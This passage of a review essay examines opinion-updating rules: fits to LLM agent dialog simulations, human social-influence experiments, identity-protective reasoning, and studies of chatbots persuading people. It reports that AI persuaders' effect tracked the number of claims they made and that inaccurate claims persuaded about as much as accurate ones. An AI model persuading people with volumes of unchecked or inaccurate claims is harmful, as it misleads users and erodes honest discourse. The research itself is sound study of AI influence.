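*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the rule by which language models update their opinions in conversation. Five copies of one model discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, starting from five positions between strongly negative and strongly positive. Noah is fictional, so the models had no facts about him. Software scored the sentiment of each message, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted each round's scores from the previous round's. They then repeated the conversation with a prompt that reminded each agent of its first opinion, and fitted anchored averaging to that version.

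| Model | Averaging: error | Averaging: weight on own view | Anchored averaging: error | Anchored averaging: anchor weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 0.02 |

The error is the sum of residuals, so a smaller number means a better fit. DeepSeek's agents followed the averaging rule almost perfectly, while the error for Mistral's agents was over 100 times as large. All the anchor weights are low. If agents weighted one another equally, an anchor weight of 0.18 would preserve about 3 per cent of the starting diversity, and a weight of 0.02 would preserve almost none. The townspeople in the test case, who had an anchor weight of 0.8, would keep 64 per cent.

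A small error is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. The prompt told agents to combine others' messages with their previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. Once the agents agree, any set of weights that sums to 1 fits the remaining rounds perfectly, so a group that agrees quickly will have a small error whatever its rule. The two error columns also can't show which rule is better, because they come from different conversations. On the same data, anchored averaging would fit at least as well as plain averaging, which is a special case of it, but here it fits worse for every model because the data differ.

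An agent's fitted weights also depend on which other agents are in its group. In a group with one agent from each model, Mistral Large went from the lowest anchor weight to the highest, 0.14, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.18 to almost zero. DeepSeek's weight on Qwen was 0.76 under the first prompt and zero under the second. He et al. caution that these results hold for one set of starting positions. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's updating rule once and reuse it in another simulation.

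When agents can answer only yes or no, their behaviour looks more like a threshold rule. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them and asked for a final answer. Agents rarely changed their answer when few peers disagreed, but became much more likely to do so once disagreement passed a certain share. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70 per cent disagreement to switch, while a dissenting minority was enough for GPT-4o mini. In an evenly divided, well-mixed group, Gemini agents would mostly keep their answers, while GPT-4o mini agents on both sides would keep switching. The threshold also depended on whether agents were switching from yes to no or from no to yes.

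A rule can reproduce a group's behaviour without being the best description of its members. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), 48 agents judged medical statements, such as the claim that doctors use terbutaline to treat asthma, after reading a summary of their neighbours' answers. The paper then fitted several simple rules to the results. The rule that best reproduced the level of agreement over time, with a fidelity of 91 to 99 per cent, used only an agent's current answer and the share of each answer in the whole population, even though the agents saw only their neighbours' answers. In groups that mixed differently trained models, the rule that best predicted individual agents' final answers also used each agent's neighbours, assigned role and underlying model.

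### Drift towards the model's own bias

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), agents had a strong bias towards accurate information, which led them to consensus whatever personas they played, according to the summary in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026). On factual questions, such agents could abandon a false belief that real people would keep, so a simulation might make lock-in look less likely than it is. On questions of value, where there is no accurate answer, agents may still drift towards whatever their model tends to favour.

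Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found a drift of this kind in opinions on whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. At first, half of the 100 agents strongly agreed that it is, and half strongly disagreed. Llama 3.2 agents moved towards agreement unless the two camps were completely separated. Gemma 3 agents stayed split almost exactly in half, however much the camps mixed. When told the distribution of their neighbours' opinions, Gemma agents moved too. Among Llama agents given the same information, agreement became the most common position even when only 10 of the 100 had agreed at first, again unless the camps were separated. Averaging and majority rule would both have kept that population on the side of disagreement.

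The updating rule in this simulation is only partly hidden. Agents chose whether to accept, reject or ignore an argument, but the researchers had already set the rule that accepting it moved an agent one point towards the speaker and rejecting it moved the agent one point away. They therefore built the possibility of repulsion into the simulation.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* takes this approach further by removing belief updating from the language model. Each agent's belief is a probability stored outside the model. One language model turns it into a spoken comment, another scores how strongly the comment supports each side, and a formula updates the listener's belief. The formula's stubbornness setting, κ (kappa), works like the number of observations an agent made before the conversation. Older evidence fades but the agent's starting view does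 not, so the rule behaves like anchored averaging.

The paper then tries to recover κ by comparing how listeners' beliefs moved with what speakers actually believed. The estimates put the seven settings in the correct order for all four language models tested, but they were mostly too low. When κ was set to 4, the estimates ranged from 2.5 to 3.8, because the models distorted beliefs when they expressed or read them. With the paper's other settings, a κ of 4 corresponds to an anchor weight of 0.55, and a κ of 2.5 to a weight of 0.43. If everyone gave everyone else equal weight, a prediction based on the 2.5 estimate would be that 18 per cent of diversity survives, while the agents' actual rule preserves 30 per cent.

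When the population mixed stubborn and pliable agents, their final beliefs closely matched those predicted by the formula for anchored averaging (R² of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). When all agents were pliable, the mean belief started at 0.50 and its final value depended on the language model. It settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The question was about rail and roads in a fictional town, so these differences probably reflect how the models express and interpret opinions rather than any preference for one policy.

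The close match with anchored averaging shows that a written rule can be preserved when translated into language and back, but it is not evidence that people follow that rule. The simulated majority's view rose smoothly as the researchers enlarged a committed minority. There was no tipping point because the paper's updating formula rules one out, whereas the human groups studied by Centola and colleagues did reach one.

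### Agents as substitutes for people

Simulations like these can show that an outcome is possible when participants exchange sentences instead of numbers. Qiu and colleagues' simulation shows that a group of agents can converge on an extreme view despite the nuance of ordinary language, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to do the same. The method proposed by He and colleagues is meant for cases where data on people's changing opinions are scarce, but in those cases nobody can check whether the agents resemble people. Savcisens and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about human behaviour.

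The weak point of these simulations is using a language model to represent the public. Using the same model to represent the AI is easier to justify, because a language model that summarises people's views is the kind of system the simulation is about. Its slants and omissions are therefore findings about a real AI source, provided that developers deploy a similar model with similar instructions.

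Copies of one model also lack the differences in susceptibility that strongly affect how much diversity remains. Savcisens and colleagues tried to create variety by giving copies of a model different occupations, but in 65 per cent of those runs, all 48 agents gave the same answer before hearing from anyone else.

Defenders of the method can reply that equations leave out what people say. Reji criticises conventional models for reducing identity, news and several kinds of belief to one number. This is a serious objection to the scalar rules. In Mäs and Flache's leisure-centre experiment, exchanging arguments had a different effect from exchanging positions, and averaging can't distinguish a new argument from a repeated one. A language model's input at least includes that difference. But researchers discard much of the content again when they score the output. The study by He and colleagues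 measured sentiment, so an angry defence of Noah could count as a negative opinion of him. Reji's own simulator, which models online discussion after an anti-immigration march in Dublin, converts each post into a number between −1 and 1.

Testing whether the extra content improves predictions requires data on how individual people's views change over several messages. Researchers could ask a few hundred people what they think about closing streets to cars and why, then send each person five chatbot messages and measure their views after each one. For the third message, half would receive a new argument and half a reworded version of the first. Agents with the same starting views and reasons would receive the same messages. The researchers would finalize the agents' prompt before seeing the human data so that they couldn't adjust its wording until the results matched.

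Researchers should then compare the agents' predictions with those of an anchored averaging formula fitted to a separate group of participants. If the agents better predict the effect of the new argument and the spread of individual responses, they have captured something that the formula leaves out. If they match only the average change, the formula gives the same answer with less computation and is easier to understand.

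Matching people's responses over five messages would still not validate a forecast for 200 rounds. A difference of 0.004 per round between agents and people could move a simulated group from 0.5 to 0.9 while a real group stayed in the middle. If individual responses to a message typically vary by 0.1, reliably detecting that difference takes about 5,000 responses, far more than a few hundred people would provide at each step.

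## Experiments on how people respond to others' estimates and opinions

Most of the updating rules described so far were derived from psychological theory or chosen for mathematical convenience. Chuang and Rogers call such models deductive and note that researchers have rarely checked the exact formulas against data. Inductive models are based on experiments in which people see someone else's answer and can revise their own.

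In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees another answer, and answers again. The weight she put on the other answer is the distance she moved toward it divided by the distance between it and her first answer. If Ana says 0.1, sees 0.5 and then says 0.18, she has moved 0.08 of the 0.4 between the two answers, so the weight is 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the other answer, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

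A response curve plots how far people move toward a message against how far the message was from their initial opinion, using many responses. Under averaging, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the weight people give the message. Under bounded confidence, it rises in a straight line, then drops to zero at the confidence limit. Under repulsion, it rises, then falls, and crosses zero at the distance where people start to move away from the message. Anchored averaging gives the same straight line as averaging if each person sees only one message.

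### Colours, objects and hidden dots

In *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015) ran this kind of experiment with 861 online participants. In one game, participants estimated what percentage of a picture had a certain colour, and in the other, they estimated how many small objects a picture showed. Most participants played in groups of six and answered three times for each picture, first alone, then after seeing the other five players' answers, and finally after seeing those players' revised answers. Errors in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

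| | Colour game | Counting game |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on the group's mean, first exposure | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Median weight, second exposure | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Typical error of a forecast that nobody changes her answer | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Reduction in error from using one typical pair of weights for everyone | 31% | 18% |
| Typical error due to people's own inconsistency | 5.4 | 8.2 |

Most people gave the group less than half the weight. The weights varied from person to person, but personality, education and gender did not explain the variation. Fitting separate weights to each participant produced worse forecasts than assuming no change, unless the researchers had data from more than about five of that participant's earlier games. Sorting people into two types required only two or three earlier games and produced slightly better forecasts than treating everyone alike.

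To measure inconsistency, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues had 207 of the participants play some games twice without telling them. Both times, the recorded answers they saw were at the same distances from their own first answer, yet their revisions differed. The researchers attribute more than two thirds of their model's prediction error to this inconsistency. That figure compares typical errors, but independent errors add up as squares. On that basis, inconsistency explains roughly 43 per cent of the squared error in the colour game and 72 per cent in the counting game. A better updating rule might therefore still improve the forecasts noticeably, although the researchers say they underestimate inconsistency.

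The typical weight people give to others' answers can hide very different reactions. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (2013), Moussaïd and colleagues asked participants general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Each participant then saw one other person's answer and confidence. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022), by Adams, White and Araujo, describes the resulting model, in which people keep their answer, move about halfway to the other answer, or adopt it, depending on how far apart the answers are and who is more confident. This matters for long-run forecasts because groups with the same average weight can retain very different amounts of diversity, as in the half-and-half town.

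Adams and colleagues tested a Bayesian rule with an online game, played 3,760 times by 257 people, in which players had to find a hidden dot. A blue circle, which players knew to be reliable, represented their own opinion. A red circle represented a rumour, and a traffic light showed how often such rumours were reliable. Players then drew their own circle as an answer. The Bayesian formula predicted their answers reasonably well when the blue and red circles were close together, but when the circles were far apart, players tended to choose one or the other instead of a point between them.

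A Bayesian with no confidence limit can still have a response curve that looks like bounded confidence. Suppose that the dot lies on a line 20 times as long as a circle's typical error, that both circles are equally precise, and that 80 per cent of red circles are reliable while the rest land at random on the line. She gives the red circle a weight of 0.47 when it is one typical error from the blue one, 0.35 at three and 0.02 at five, because a distant red circle is probably one of the random ones. If she knew that all red circles were reliable, she would give the red circle a weight of 0.5 at any distance.

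### People who do not move

Several experiments have found that people most often respond to another opinion by keeping their own, though the measured share depends on how answers are recorded. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, refitted data from eleven experiments and online sources. In data from Takács, Flache and Mäs, who used a 100-point scale, between 56 and 60 per cent of answers did not change. In the hidden-dot game, nobody's answer stayed exactly the same, because the software recorded mouse positions to the pixel.

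Thompson and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that a person responds to a message at all, separately from how far she moves when she responds. In the hidden-dot game, they estimated that players responded to the rumour 45 per cent of the time when it was 20 per cent reliable and 81 per cent of the time when it was 80 per cent reliable. Once the model allowed for players who ignored the rumour, a straight line predicted the responses better than a flexible curve.

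This model assumes everyone has the same response probability, so the estimates don't show whether the same people ignore every message. Averaging still leads to consensus, only more slowly, if everyone ignores a random half of an AI's messages, but not if half the people ignore all of them.

### An experiment with Facebook users

Vande Kerckhove and colleagues avoided political and religious questions because they paid participants for accuracy. In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer and colleagues asked participants about politics. They first ran 320 simulations, and the outcome depended on how far apart two views must be before influence turns negative. They then set out to measure that distance.

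The researchers recruited 199 people in the Netherlands for their first study through Facebook advertisements. They chose people interested in politics, expecting them to hold strong views. Each participant used a slider to show how strongly she supported or opposed government spending on development aid. She then read a Facebook post of 100 to 200 words that argued for one side, said where she thought its author stood, and used the slider again to give her own position. The study also covered tax deals with multinational companies. The researchers excluded 35 people for reasons such as rushing or failing an attention quiz, and analysed 311 responses.

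They fitted the influence-response function in this form, where d is the distance to the message and β is α × γ:

- movement towards the message = α × d − β × d²

The paper's table of results gives α = 0.209 and β = 0.259, so people start to move away (influence turns negative) at a distance of α/β, or 81 per cent of the scale. The text of the paper uses 0.221 and 0.276, which give 80 per cent. It also gives the ratio inverted, as β/α, which would be about 1.24 and is the value of γ.

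The evidence for this turning point is weak. The largest movement towards the message that the fitted curve predicts is 0.04, when the message is 0.4 away, while individual answers scatter around the curve by about 0.21. For someone at the opposite end of the scale from the message, the model predicts a movement of 0.05 away from it, which is at most about one standard deviation from zero given the reported uncertainty in α and β. Keijzer and colleagues say they found weak evidence of repulsion but could not rule out that there was none. They regard the weakening of influence with distance as better supported, but there is little reason to, because a simpler model with a weight of 0.04 at every distance fitted the data equally well.

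The wording of the posts had a clearer effect. Some posts used words about harm and fairness, which earlier research links to the political left, and others used words about loyalty, authority and purity. In the fitted model, people at either political extreme moved towards posts in their own side's moral language, however far the posts' opinions were from their own. People furthest to the right moved away from posts that used words about harm and fairness, even when they already nearly agreed with them. Among the 62 participants who answered a follow-up survey a week later, the posts' influence remained and appeared to have grown, but the moral wording no longer helped predict their answers.

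The second study recruited 272 people and showed them short statements written by participants in the first. About a third saw no statement on one of the two topics. Their answers changed about as much as those of people who had read one (p = 0.39), so the study detected no influence. Under the simplest model, the estimated weight was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Accounting for how politically distant participants felt from the writer made little difference.

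### Putting the estimates back into the simulation

Keijzer and colleagues then reran their simulation with the estimates from the first study. Each simulated person hears from a set of like-minded people, which they call a filter bubble, so a larger bubble means less personalization. Across 10,000 runs, larger bubbles led to less polarization. If the estimates are right, showing people more distant views would reduce polarization, contrary to Zuckerberg's warning.

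Repulsion was too rare in these runs to push people apart, because views started evenly spread over the scale, which puts only 4 per cent of pairs more than 0.8 apart. If half the people instead start at 0.05 and half at 0.95, any two people from opposite camps are far enough apart to repel each other, and with α and β fixed at their estimates, each camp moves to its end of the scale. Keijzer and colleagues acknowledge that their even starting spread may have made consensus too easy, and that in reality people with extreme views speak up more often.

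The simulation also makes the result look more certain than it is. For each encounter, it drew new values of α and β at random from the range that the data made plausible. This treats the researchers' uncertainty about people in general as variation between conversations, so much of it averages out over a run. A better test would draw the two values once per run and count how many runs end in polarization.

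The forecast also depends on which study is used. The second study's central estimates, α = 0.176 and β = 0.356, put the turning point at 49 per cent of the scale, almost the same as in the illustrative model of Flache and colleagues, in which everyone ended up in one of two opposed camps. The second study's estimates are too imprecise to support that forecast, but they show that there is little evidence to distinguish it from the optimistic one.

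### Other searches for repulsion

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested for repulsion, in which people move their opinions away from someone else's, and found none. The reanalysis by Thompson and colleagues supports this finding. Among participants who changed their answers, the average strength of the pull towards the source was 0.35 when the experiment had led them to dislike the source and 0.31 in the control condition.

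These results are mostly compatible with the slight signs of repulsion in the Dutch study. Keijzer and colleagues also suggest that the topic matters. In their reading, earlier studies tend to find repulsion on issues tied to party loyalty but not on more trivial issues, and they count the 2016 experiments among the latter. They cite a field experiment by Bail and colleagues in which people who saw posts from the opposing party over a longer period moved further from that party.

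In all the data that Thompson and colleagues refitted, including votes in the US Congress and posts on social media, influence was positive at all observed distances. But their model gives everyone the same response curve, so it could miss a minority who move away from a particular group. The result may also depend on who counts as a source. An earlier study of the US Senate by Liu and Srivastava found repulsion, but it took senators' contacts from committee membership and seating, whereas Thompson and colleagues used the bills that members sponsored together.

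### What can pass for influence

A person's answer can move towards a message even if the message has no effect. Someone whose first answer happens to be unusually extreme will tend to give a more moderate one next time, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose the townspeople's settled views have a variance of 0.080, as in the test case, and each answer differs from the settled view by a random error of about 0.1, which adds a variance of 0.010. If the message is the group's average, townspeople who ignore it will appear to give it a weight of 0.010/0.090, or 0.11.

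The repeated games of Vande Kerckhove and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in practice. If a participant's first answer was higher the second time she saw a picture, the software raised all the recorded answers by the same amount. Under averaging, her revised answer should have risen by the full amount too. It rose by only 67 per cent of that amount in the colour game and 74 per cent in the counting game, presumably because people also looked at the picture again. Part of the weight in the table may therefore reflect this second look. A control group that answers twice without seeing a message can measure this effect. The first Dutch study didn't have one, and the second, which did, found no influence.

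By contrast, the scale can hide repulsion. Anyone who is 0.9 away from a message must be within 0.1 of an end of the scale, so they have little room to move further away. In the first Dutch study, 19 per cent of the initial answers were already at an end. Keijzer and colleagues corrected for this by treating a final answer at the end of the slider as "at least this extreme", but they could not do this for first answers or for participants' guesses about the author's position. The effect they were looking for is also small. Their estimates imply a movement of 0.022 away from the message at a distance of 0.9. Detecting that reliably would take about 730 responses at that distance, but the study had 311 at all distances combined.

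When people see several messages, researchers usually don't know which one they paid attention to. Suppose Chloe, whose opinion is at 0.5, sees posts at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, reads only the first, and moves to 0.52. A researcher who compares her with the average post, at 0.3, will conclude that she was repelled. More often, averaging the messages makes influence look weaker than it is. In simulated data from Thompson and colleagues, where each person responded to one source at a time, a model that used the average of all sources underestimated the strength of influence by 59 per cent.

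Averaging over sources can also hide the shape of the response curve. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues tested whether movement was proportional to the distance from the group's mean and found no evidence against this. When Thompson and colleagues assumed that each participant in the counting game attended to one of the five answers, a curve fitted the same data better than a straight line. Allowing for attention improved predictions in 14 of the 15 datasets they constructed, although this doesn't prove that people attend to one source at a time. An experiment that shows each person a single message avoids the uncertainty about which source they attended to.

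### Why one message is not enough

Even a perfect measurement of how people respond to one message would not determine the long-run forecast. The table shows the variance of the five townspeople's views under three rules that give identical results after one round. The third rule is the two-stage version of anchoring from *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Here, each person moves a quarter of the way to the message, then mixes in her original view with a weight of 0.2.

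| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Two-stage anchoring | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

A second message distinguishes averaging from ordinary anchored averaging, but barely from the two-stage version. After two messages, Ana is at 0.244 under averaging and 0.228 under two-stage anchoring. If answers scatter by 0.21, as in the first Dutch study, it would take about 1,350 people like Ana to tell these apart reliably, even if the rest of the model were known exactly. After five messages, she is at 0.369 under averaging and 0.284 under two-stage anchoring, and about 50 people would be enough. Once an experiment has a reasonable number of participants, extra messages therefore help more than extra people.

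The best evidence here on repeated exposure comes from Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, who found that the median weight people gave to others' estimates fell from about 0.33 at the first exposure to about 0.19 at the second. Under plain averaging the weight would not fall, and under ordinary anchored averaging it would fall to zero if the group's mean stayed the same. Two-stage anchoring can reproduce both medians and, if we treat them as one person's weights, implies that about 21 per cent of the variance would remain in the long run. If people simply settle, with the weight falling by the same proportion each time, about 17 per cent would remain. If the weight stayed at 0.19, no variance would remain. A third exposure would have helped to distinguish this last case from the other two, because the weight should be about 0.1 in those cases and 0.19 in this one.

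The fall might also mean that people partly recognise repetition. The revised answers participants saw in the last round contained little new information about the picture, so a Bayesian who counted each piece of evidence once would hardly have moved. Participants still moved about a fifth of the way, which is consistent with some double counting.

Once the messages stop, settled views would stay where they are, while anchored views would return to where they started. In the Dutch follow-up a week later, participants had not drifted back, which favours settling, but the study had only 62 participants and no control group. If a developer withdrew a slanted AI, its users' views would recover without further action only if they were anchored.

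## Experiments on identity-protective reasoning and on AI as the source

Taking the wrong side on gun control can put a person's friendships at risk, unlike misjudging the colours in a picture. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people reason differently about questions that mark group membership. According to his identity-protective cognition thesis, they interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with a group they value. A person who changes her mind about gun control has almost no effect on national policy, but her friends may stop trusting her. Protecting those friendships can therefore be in her interest even if it makes her beliefs less accurate.

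Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compared this thesis with the more familiar idea that people disagree about risks because they understand too little science. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. These data count against the cream, because 75 per cent of users improved compared with 84 per cent of non-users, but it looks effective to anyone who only compares 223 with 107. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Some participants saw the outcome labels swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

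When the problem was about a skin cream, participants who scored higher on a numeracy test were more often right. When it was about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and Kahan and colleagues found a wider split among the most numerate. Highly numerate participants were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for the least numerate. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not confirm that numeracy widens the split.

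A Bayesian multiplies her odds by a number that expresses how strongly the evidence favours one side. Under Kahan's thesis, her loyalties change that number. Suppose a report on street closures should quadruple the odds that closures hurt trade. If Ben's friends all support closures, he may only double them, and he then needs two such reports to move as far as one should have moved him. Multiplying by 1 would leave his odds unchanged, and only a number below 1 would lower them. Identity-protective reasoning can therefore slow belief updating without reversing it.

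### Group loyalty or prior belief

The psychologists Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object that this kind of experiment can't isolate the effect of loyalty, because people's politics are correlated with what they already believe about the facts. A participant who thinks that gun bans fail may be surprised by the 223 and check the arithmetic. Someone who expected the ban to work has less reason to check. The two can give different answers even if neither cares what her friends think. This would also explain a wider split among numerate people, who are more likely to find the right answer when they check.

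In studies published in 2021, the three psychologists measured participants' prior factual beliefs and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still had an effect, which supports part of Kahan's thesis. But reasoning ability increased the effect of prior beliefs, not the effect of political identity.

Trust in the source creates a similar ambiguity, since a Bayesian may doubt a source that contradicts her beliefs. Michael Thaler's 2024 paper *The Fake News Effect* describes an experiment designed to avoid both problems. A participant first answers a politically relevant factual question with a number that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. She then reads a message saying either that the truth is above her guess or that it is below. The message comes from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and she has to judge which. She considers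 both messages equally likely from either source, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the message's direction. Participants nevertheless trusted messages more when they favoured their own party.

Prior beliefs don't easily explain this result, because the participant's guess already takes them into account. This inference depends on her guess being the true midpoint of her beliefs. The result is better evidence for motivated reasoning than the gun-ban table, but it concerns how much people trust a message, and people can distrust a message without shifting their beliefs away from it.

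### The search for backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to correct, a result that became known as the backfire effect. Students read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added that investigators had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed them.

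Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in a 2019 paper reporting five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They tested corrections on 52 issues, chosen partly because they were politically divisive, and none backfired. This makes backfire a poor default assumption for factual corrections, though some individual participants may still have moved away from the facts.

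In a 2018 field experiment that is harder to dismiss, Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared posts by politicians and commentators from the opposing party. Republicans who followed it became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but their shift was not statistically significant. Unlike someone reading a correction, these participants saw posts from known opponents day after day. Repulsion by group could explain the Republicans' shift, and so could biased assimilation if they spent the month finding fault with the posts.

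Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* brings together survey experiments in which people on both sides of an issue moved in the direction of the information they read, by similar amounts. This pattern is evidence against backfire, but it doesn't fit plain averaging either. Suppose Ana, at 0.1, and Eli, at 0.9, read an argument for closing all the streets, which is position 1. If both average with a weight of 0.1, Ana moves up by 0.09 and Eli by 0.01, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72. If both move up by 0.05, the gap stays at 0.80. Equal shifts are closer to the directional updating that Starnini and colleagues describe. With equal shifts, an AI that kept making the argument would move the whole town towards full closure, but diversity would fall only when people reached the end of the scale.

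### Chatbots and people who disagree with them

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The AI argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position on average. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

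Averaging could produce both the 15.2-point movement among opponents and the 9.4-point movement in the whole sample. If the AI's position counts as 100 and everyone gives it a weight of 0.2, these movements imply average starting points of 24 and 53, which are plausible for the two groups. But directional updating could produce the same pattern, because people who already agree have less room to move up. Bounded confidence fits badly unless the limit is wide, because with a narrow limit opponents would have ignored the AI. The averages don't rule out the weak repulsion that Keijzer and colleagues estimated, which would affect only people more than about 80 points from the AI's position.

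*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Of those who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

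Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

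This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the AI's advantage. In an experiment with 5,267 participants, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than human campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, fewer than the unrestricted AI systems in the 2026 experiments wrote in an average message.

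A rule that uses only the AI's position therefore omits the main reason some chatbots were more persuasive than others. Argument-exchange models can include it, because their agents respond to new arguments. A Bayesian could also respond to arguments, but she would need to judge which ones to believe. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly do that. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

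### When the AI belongs to the other side

Repulsion by group predicts that people will move away from an AI they associate with their opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change the belief over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that the sources used to train ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. A stronger warning added facts about the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

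| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

Participants who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, but on average they still moved towards the AI's position. If people update by averaging, a 28 per cent lower weight means the AI could still persuade them, but would need roughly 40 per cent more conversations to move them equally far.

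The percentages are less certain than the difference between the groups. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a belief at least moderately strongly, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall. If it accounts for a fall of 0.2 in each group, the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 34 per cent. If it accounts for a fall of 0.86, the participants who read that warning weren't persuaded at all.

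A Bayesian would also discount a source after reading that it was biased, so the overall result doesn't demonstrate identity protection. But the warnings reduced persuasion even among people whose mistaken belief ran against their party's position, which is harder to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account. A Republican who supports rent control and reads that ChatGPT leans left, for example, should find its argument against rent control more convincing, because the argument goes against its supposed bias. A general warning that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect, so doubts about AI in general don't explain this either. The evidence is weaker because the paper counted the belief that trade deficits are bad as contrary to the Republican position, although Donald Trump has long campaigned on that belief.

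Labelling a chatbot as foreign had less effect than labelling it as partisan. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot they believed was either American or Chinese. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their initial view. Before the debate, participants trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" model less, but it changed their attitudes about as much as the "American" one. People with a defensive attachment to their country's greatness changed their attitudes less under either label, which suggests general resistance to persuasion rather than hostility to a rival. With about 200 people per label, the experiment had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning, though additional statistical tests largely favoured no difference between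 the labels.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans stated their view on an issue that mattered to them. They then talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The experiment varied the chatbot's party and opinion separately, and participants' positions ended up about the same in all four conditions.

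Under the repulsion model of Kann and Feng, people should have moved away from their own view when an opponent agreed with it. Under biased assimilation, people who heard agreement should have become more extreme than those who heard disagreement. The experiment found neither effect, but it was a weak test of increased extremity because participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own view, and many probably began near the top of the scale.

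The conversations did change how people saw the parties. Compared with participants who heard agreement from their own side, those who heard it from an opponent felt warmer towards the opposing party and thought its members' views were closer to their own. Almost all of these differences had disappeared a month later. Models of group-based repulsion usually treat hostility as fixed, but in this experiment it changed within one conversation, at least temporarily.

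An AI might also make group membership matter more to people. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) reports an experiment in which 122 people spent ten minutes on a simulated social network whose other members were AI agents discussing a universal basic income. Confrontational agents made group identity more salient to participants than moderate agents did. The same person might therefore follow an averaging rule in a calm discussion and protect her identity in a hostile one.

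### The AI label and repeated exposure

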